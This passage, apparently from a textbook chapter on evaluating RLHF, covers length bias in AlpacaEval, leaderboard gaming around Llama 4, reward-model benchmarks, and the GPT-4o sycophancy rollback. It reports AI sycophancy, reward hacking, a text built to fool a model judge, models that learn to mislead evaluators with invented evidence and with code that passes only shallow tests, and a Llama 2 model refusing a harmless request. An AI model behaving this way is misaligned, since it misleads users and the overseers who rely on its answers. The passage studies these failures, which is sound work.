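The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

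Length alone doesn't explain the win rates in the last column. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the chosen answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length-only reward won 56% of the time with 118 tokens, so its answers must have improved in some other way. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write longer answers. Their results are more damaging to the learned reward models, which did no better than the length-only reward.

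### Adjusting AlpacaEval for length

AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because people in their data had a similar bias toward longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit that bias. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

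Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(judge prefers the model) = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the differences)

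The model term represents how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard the instruction is. The coefficient φ measures how much length affects the verdict, and the tanh function makes each additional word count for less. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives the corrected win rate.

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1) = 0.76, so the formula predicts that the judge will choose the model's answer 59% of the time. Without the length term, the prediction falls to 40%.

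After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the researchers changed how much detail they requested. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length bias.

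The correction created a new way to cheat, because a developer could cut bad answers down to a few characters and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the truncated set had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that gives the same uninformative text in reply to every question. Constant answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. But a text designed to confuse the judge won 76.9% of the time, and the length correction raised this to 86.5% because the text was short. The best verified model had a corrected win rate of 57.5%. The null model also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

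The experiment shows that a system can get a high score from a model judge without answering the questions. A person reading a few of the outputs would have noticed this at once, much as people noticed the boat going in circles when they watched it. Because the experiment used a judge from 2023 and a deliberate attack, it doesn't show that the scores of ordinary chatbots were wrong.

### The Llama 4 entry

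In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which placed it second. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the developer Simon Willison at first assumed the ranked model was the released one. He added a correction when he noticed that Meta's announcement attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version".

Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference", and they published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the customized version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the operators rated the downloadable version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to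 AiNews. Meta said that it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality" and that it often tries out several variants. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit", explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The rating of 1417 may well have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but people mistook it for the rating of a different model. Commercial promotion explains this episode better than the research habits of NLP or RL do.

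### Choosing the best of many private entries

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test several unnamed models at once and did not have to publish the scores of the ones they dropped.

Selecting in this way inflates the winner's score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters 27 variants that each have a true rating of 1300. With a limited number of votes, each measured rating will be off by chance, typically by about 10 points, and the highest of the 27 will usually be around 1320. If a competitor enters a single model with the same true rating, its expected score is 1300. The 20-point gap implies that the developer's model would win 53% of comparisons between the two, when the true rate is 50%.

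Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to the live Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The operators, who now call themselves Arena, replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score exploits this kind of random error.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent results from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The operators objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The operators estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. They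 are right that it shrinks. If the winner in the example above receives as many new votes as it had before, its expected lead falls from 20 points to 10.

However, new votes remove only the part of the lead that came from luck. If one variant uses more lists and emoticons and voters like them, that advantage will last. Arena wrote that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement. In the researchers' second test, two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, and some of that gap might have remained after new votes.

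Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wanted a footnote for each top model showing how many variants its developer had tested and what the others had scored. Some RL researchers had created a similar problem by running many trials and reporting only the best few. The Arena's operators agreed to a smaller change. If a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the operators would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model has 2,000 new votes.

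The researchers also accused the operators of favoring large companies. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which a developer can use for training. When they fine-tuned a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result doesn't show how much an Arena rating would rise. They also said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and the operators need the cooperation of the companies they rank.

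### Is style part of usefulness?

Correcting for length or formatting assumes that they shouldn't count. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert argues that style is inseparable from the information it presents and that people value it for good reason. Meta's earlier Llama 3 models were more succinct than their rivals, and he attributes their high Arena scores to a more enjoyable personality. If RLHF only made models more fun to use, he writes, "that is delivered value". He also cites Starling Beta, which climbed ten places in the Arena after PPO training. Its answers became longer, but he thinks the extra length helped readers.

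Lambert nevertheless harshly criticizes developers who pursued chat scores for their own sake. Around 2023 and 2024, many papers announced small models that beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but few people used those models. Training for higher chat scores had made some of them worse at math or coding. Olmo 3's developers later chose a final version with better math, coding and reasoning scores over versions that model judges rated higher.

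I find his defense of style convincing for headings that help readers find something and jokes they enjoy, but less convincing for features that make an answer look more careful than it is. We can't tell from a single vote whether the reader found the answer clear or was merely impressed by it.

The Arena's operators offer a partial solution called style control. They add the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry regression, much as AlpacaEval's developers did with length. The adjusted ratings estimate how models would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting. But the regression doesn't distinguish answers that are long because of padding from those that are long because they contain more substance. It also omits unmeasured features, such as a confident tone or a habit of agreeing with the user.

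### How researchers use the rankings

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect comparisons with the best current models, and one called this "a tradition". The two researchers in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Seven of the eight chose models mainly on colleagues' advice, and seven wanted leaderboards to show cost, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had recommended for NLP benchmarks in 2020.

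This fits the idea that leaderboards are especially influential in NLP, but the evidence is weak. The researchers recruited through one university and by personal referral, with at most three people from any field. They did not include RL as a separate group, so the interviews can't show how habits in RL differ. All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed benchmarks, partly because they found them easier to interpret. However, five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer had just shown them a short overview of the two kinds.

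### What votes can't reveal

The Arena is still influential in late 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026) describes the Arena leaderboard as widely cited and uses Arena votes to study whether people have become harder to please. The ratings alone could not show this because they are relative. If voters became stricter about every model by the same amount, the gaps between the models' ratings would stay the same.

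A leaderboard rating measures which answers voters prefer, so it can't show whether the best model's answers are true. Preference fine-tuning relies on the same kind of judgment, since labelers also choose between two answers. Public votes can still expose flaws specific to a reward model, such as those that led OpenAI's heavily optimized policy to write garbled summaries in 2020, because people dislike the resulting answers. But votes can't expose an error that people share with the reward model. If most readers prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, training will make confident mistakes more common and raise the model's rating. Collecting more votes would only measure that preference more precisely.

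Finding such errors requires testing something else, such as whether a program runs or a fact is correct. *Evaluation*, a chapter in the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook, describes a shift from chat-focused to reasoning-focused tests and says that popular evaluations reflect the training goals of their time. Researchers have also extended public voting to code completion, scientific questions and data analysis. *DSArena* (2026), a platform for data-analysis agents, asks voters to explain their choices and records objective features of how each analysis ran and what its report contained.

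## Benchmarks for reward models

Developers who use RLHF have to choose a reward model long before a chat leaderboard can rank the finished model. Until 2024, they mostly judged reward models by accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often the model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen. Lambert and Calandra (2023) noted in *The Alignment Ceiling* that this accuracy often peaked at only 60–75%, and that researchers seldom tested reward models for other qualities, such as consistency or resistance to attack.

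Their larger worry was objective mismatch, the subject of a paper the two had co-written in 2020. The term comes from model-based RL, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Those predictions can become more accurate on average without earning the agent more reward. A walking robot, for example, gains little from better predictions about its arms if it still predicts its feet's movements poorly.

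In RLHF, developers tend to assume that an accurate reward model will produce a good policy, and that a policy with a high reward will do well in the final tests. Lambert and Calandra trace this assumption partly to RL engineering, where people take a rising reward as a sign that the agent is improving. Their examples of bad outcomes include a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. DPO does not fully solve the problem, because developers still have to choose the right preference data and final tests.

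### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert then led the team that built *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first public benchmark for reward models. Like an ordinary NLP benchmark, it has an accuracy score and a public leaderboard. Each of the 2,985 items contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the better answer scores higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

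Test sets from earlier RLHF projects recorded annotators' preferences, and disagreement among annotators limited accuracy on them to between 60% and 70%. RewardBench looked for pairs in which one answer was better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer. This made the labels more reliable but shifted the test from preference toward correctness.

| Category | Items | What the reward model should prefer | Score of the top model, ArmoRM |
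|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | The clearly better answer to an ordinary request | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the question asked, over a polished answer to a slightly different one | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, and answering harmless ones that sound dangerous | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | 97.3 |

The overall score also includes the older test sets at half weight. ArmoRM scored 74.3 on those, so its overall score was (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

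The detailed safety scores are more informative than the total. The reward model UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but it preferred the helpful answer for 95% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model whose probabilities can serve as rewards, preferred the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests but the helpful answer for only 42% of the harmless ones. A policy trained on UltraRM-13B's scores would probably help too readily, and one trained on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat's would refuse too often.

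Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks often took prompts from the tests that researchers later used to grade policies, and this overlap alone could make a benchmark seem good at predicting a policy's performance.

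The new categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and ties. A typical item in the ties category is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The scoring rule therefore checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right ones. Accuracy in the other categories doesn't depend on the size of these gaps.

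### Whether a higher score yields a better policy

Testing a reward model with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes. Training a policy against that model with PPO took Malik and colleagues two days on 16 GPUs. The benchmark could therefore save developers a lot of money if its scores predict how good the policy will be. The RewardBench team said in 2024 that checking this was the crucial next step.

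Ivison and colleagues checked it with four reward models they had trained on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of datasets. The last two columns give average scores on their benchmarks, first when the reward model only selected the best of several answers and then after PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
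| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy, but all four policies are within 1.2 points of one another, a spread that could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that almost 19 extra points on RewardBench brought no measurable benefit.

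In a larger test, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. Their scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark works well for best-of-n. For PPO, the researchers used 17 reward models and one starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model that averaged 54.1 before training. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

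| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, after RL | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, before RL | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu, before RL | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, with people's choices deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies. But nine Tulu reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these policies came from the reward model with the second-lowest score. The Llama reward model had the highest score of all 17 but barely improved the policy.

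Malik and colleagues attribute the last result to lineage, because the Llama reward model and the Tulu policy had been fine-tuned differently. They also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were trained from. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the high scorer. The advice is sensible, but it rests on three Llama reward models and a single policy. Lineage is also not the only thing that has to match, since two Tulu reward models trained on unfamiliar prompts did worse than the nine, at 57.0 and 58.5.

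Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared reward models by having people vote on the policies trained with them. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored them. The researchers used each reward model's scores to form pairs of chosen and rejected answers, then trained a separate policy on those pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers. The best policy was rated 1216 and the worst 1172, which gives the best an expected win rate of 56% against the worst. Four of the nine policies did no better than the original Llama model, which was rated 1178. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, came last.

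RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these ratings. But Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that scored high on RewardBench, so the scores varied little, which made a correlation harder to detect. A reward model's accuracy on individual Chatbot Arena votes predicted the ratings best, and the researchers reported a correlation of 0.77 between their own benchmark and the ratings. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average performance did. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

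With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had many measures to choose from. The best predictor and the final ratings both came from votes on the same website, so a shared taste for a certain style could have strengthened the correlation. It fell slightly when the researchers adjusted the ratings for style. The two most successful reward models came from a project that several of the researchers had worked on.

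### Correct rankings with scores too close together

RL researchers have less reason than NLP researchers to expect accuracy alone to show whether a reward model is good. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the goal of RLHF is a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. Perfect accuracy can also be insufficient, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much.

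Suppose a policy writes three answers to a request equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. The first model's scores are 0.01 apart and the second's are 1 apart. RLOO, the variant of REINFORCE described earlier, weights each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other two.

| Answer | Reward with gaps of 0.01 | RLOO weight | Reward with gaps of 1 | RLOO weight |
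|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | −0.01 | −0.015 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both reward models are 100% accurate, but the weights from the first are 100 times smaller, so at the same learning rate the policy hardly changes. Longer training would not fix this, because of the KL penalty. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy writes the best answer about 22,000 (e^10) times as often as the middle one under the second reward model, but only about 1.1 (e^0.1) times as often under the first.

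Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the rewards over the answers that the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

In the example, the variances are about 0.00007 and 0.67, a ratio of 10,000. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 / ∛variance. Dividing the variance by 10,000 therefore makes this minimum about 22 times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small training steps, which real training only approximates.

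A developer could fix the first reward model in the example by multiplying its scores by 100, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help a reward model that spreads its scores widely over answers in general but gives nearly equal scores to the ones this policy writes. Such a model might give gibberish −10 and a brilliant essay 10, yet score all of the policy's usual answers within 0.02 of one another. It could still get a perfect score on a benchmark, and it might work perfectly with a different policy whose answers it separates well. Which of two reward models is better can therefore depend on the policy. This may partly explain why the Llama reward models improved Tulu so little.

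To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO and treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. The true reward rose much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones, some of which ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. Early in training, an imperfect reward model with high variance even worked better than the true reward. With more training, the gains from imperfect models leveled off and sometimes reversed, a pattern known as over-optimization.

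Measuring a reward model's variance can't replace measuring its accuracy. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and the reward it assigned rose the most, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. In the first experiment, an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. These figures come from very few reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to make accuracy look like a poor measure.

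The theory also explains why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-n performance much better than PPO performance. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however small the gaps between scores.

### The yearly test of translation metrics

Translation researchers practiced meta-evaluation, the evaluation of evaluation methods, long before anyone built a benchmark for reward models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, credits a 2007 paper with popularizing it through an annual shared task that compares translation metrics. Researchers in this tradition distinguish a metric's system-level performance, or how well it ranks whole translation systems, from its segment-level performance, or how well it ranks individual translations. A metric can rank systems well without ranking individual outputs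 well, as Böhm and colleagues found with ROUGE.

Frick and colleagues' results suggest that segment-level performance matters more for preference fine-tuning than the ability to rank whole systems. A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was their best predictor of a policy's rating, whereas its ability to rank 20 chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with that rating.

Gehrmann thinks RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results poorly partly because its accuracy score is closer to a system-level test. This is hard to accept, since picking the best of four answers to one prompt is a judgment about single texts. His stronger complaint is that the benchmark ignores calibration, or whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' findings. However, the benchmark's ties category does consider the sizes of the gaps between scores.

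### How separate the two literatures are

Gehrmann mainly argues that researchers working on metrics and those working on reward models address the same problem but ignore each other's work. He collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of their references for words such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations were to the other field. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers were to work in their own field, and these papers mostly cited machine learning conferences rather than NLP ones.

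Gehrmann urges caution about the exact figures, because a keyword search misses some papers and wrongly includes others. The study also doesn't establish how many citations between the fields would be healthy. Still, the pattern was stable over five years, and it is some of the most direct evidence that a research field's habits affected which tests people knew about.

Gehrmann also tried to show the drawbacks of the separation. One reward-model benchmark tests whether a model can identify which of two translations human raters preferred. Its creators had concluded that the hard items called for more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with only 550 million parameters, on those items and compared its accuracy with that of the two best language models.

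| Judge | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi was clearly the best judge of translations into Chinese and about as good as Aya on translations into German. It was far behind GPT-4o on translations into English, and it averaged 68 over the four directions, against 72 for GPT-4o. The result shows that the benchmark lacked a competitive baseline that takes little compute, but not that translation researchers had already solved the problem.

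Gehrmann's history of the split is partly wrong. He writes that the InstructGPT paper has no references to earlier work on RL for text generation and "no evaluation of the reward model". But the paper cites such work on translation and reports how accurately its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data was not used in training. Lambert and Calandra cite the paper as a source for their 60–75% range.

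Translation researchers compared the learned metric BLEURT with rival metrics in their yearly shared task before anyone trained a system on it, as Shu and colleagues later did by using it as a reward. OpenAI's summarization team compared its reward model with ROUGE, but Gehrmann notes that the team did not compare it with the newer learned metrics or test it on existing collections of human ratings. InstructGPT reports its reward model's accuracy only across groups of labelers, so the figures can't show whether a different kind of scorer would have done better.

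OpenAI may have had a practical reason to skip that comparison in 2022. Metrics usually measure one quality in one kind of text, and Gehrmann acknowledges that a reward model has to score responses to many kinds of request and apply a company's rules about what to refuse. No translation metric could have graded a poem or a refusal. This justification is much weaker for summaries, which metric researchers had studied for years.

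## The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version had done well in the company's tests and pleased the users who tried it first, but it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

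### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, the company wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave much more detail about the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with RL on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects what the model learns. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using feedback, memory of users and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

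OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changes that look harmless individually can add up, as in this invented example. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.25, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the ideal policy would write the frank answer about 55 times as often as the flattering one before any changes, about 12 times as often after one change, and about 0.6 times as often after all three.

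The company called this explanation an early assessment. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but perhaps not in general. Neither post gives the reward weights or compares models trained with and without each change, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

### Why the update went ahead

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations of math, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran A/B tests with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between paired answers and usage patterns.

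None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Internal experts also talked with the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

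The A/B test was not an independent check because it counted the same kind of click that the update had added to the training reward. A model that had learned to attract clicks would therefore also do well in the test. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same circularity in their 2019 work on summarization. A click also records a user's immediate reaction, before any bad advice has had consequences.

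A/B testing is standard in consumer software, so commercial habits explain the launch decision better than the evaluation practices of NLP or RL do. The expert testers worked more like the early NLP researchers who judged toy demonstrations by watching them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the review's only hint of the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

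OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give spot checks more weight, and let volunteers try some models early.

Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Another commentary, *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, pointed to a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argued that the update had worsened an existing pattern. If so, restoring the earlier version did not remove the problem, though such anecdotes can't show how common the problem was.

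### Earlier evidence that people reward agreement

Tests for sycophancy had been public for about 18 months when OpenAI launched the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4. In one test, the user replied to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

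To find out whether human choices encouraged this behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how strongly that feature predicts people's choices. This is the Bradley-Terry model with named features in place of a reward model's score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

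Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to win. The effects were small. A single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. A small preference can still matter once training optimizes for it, as the preference for longer summaries did at OpenAI in 2020.

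Sharma and colleagues also wrote persuasive answers that agreed with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

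This was a severe test, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates. The crowdworkers could not look up facts, which made errors more likely. But they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does might find agreement more appealing.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During RL, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often, but it was already sycophantic before RL. Using the reward model instead to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Human preferences were therefore probably one cause of sycophancy among several.

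*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It used three datasets, including Anthropic's data and votes from Chatbot Arena, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy only as endorsing false beliefs, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count.

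These results make it unlikely that training on preference data causes flattery for all topics and users, though it may for some. They don't establish what happened with GPT-4o, because neither Sharma's study nor the 2026 study used ChatGPT's thumbs-up data.

### Approval without correctness

A model can win approval without giving a better answer by flattering the user or by giving a wrong answer that sounds convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. They used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

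The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted before and after RLHF |
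|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, as programmers spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

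After RLHF, the reading model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. One such program passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its error was easy to find.

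The flawed reward, rather than RL itself, seems to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The study is limited by its small models and the little time it gave evaluators. Requiring an argument for one of two answers also gives persuasion a larger role than it has in many ordinary requests. For programming, the researchers lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward only simulated hurried human judgment, though its correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

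Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training, and evaluators accept 45 of the right answers each time. If they accept 20 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 33 afterwards, approval rises from 65% to 78% while accuracy stays at 50%. With a reward model trained on such judgments, the reward curve would rise while benchmark scores held steady, so the model would appear to have become more helpful without losing ability.

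A targeted test instead measures how often people accept wrong answers, a rate that rises from 40% to 66% in this example. To test for sycophancy, researchers ask the same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion and measure how much accuracy falls. An ordinary benchmark includes only the neutral version, so a model can keep its score while it increasingly agrees with users' mistakes.

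### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

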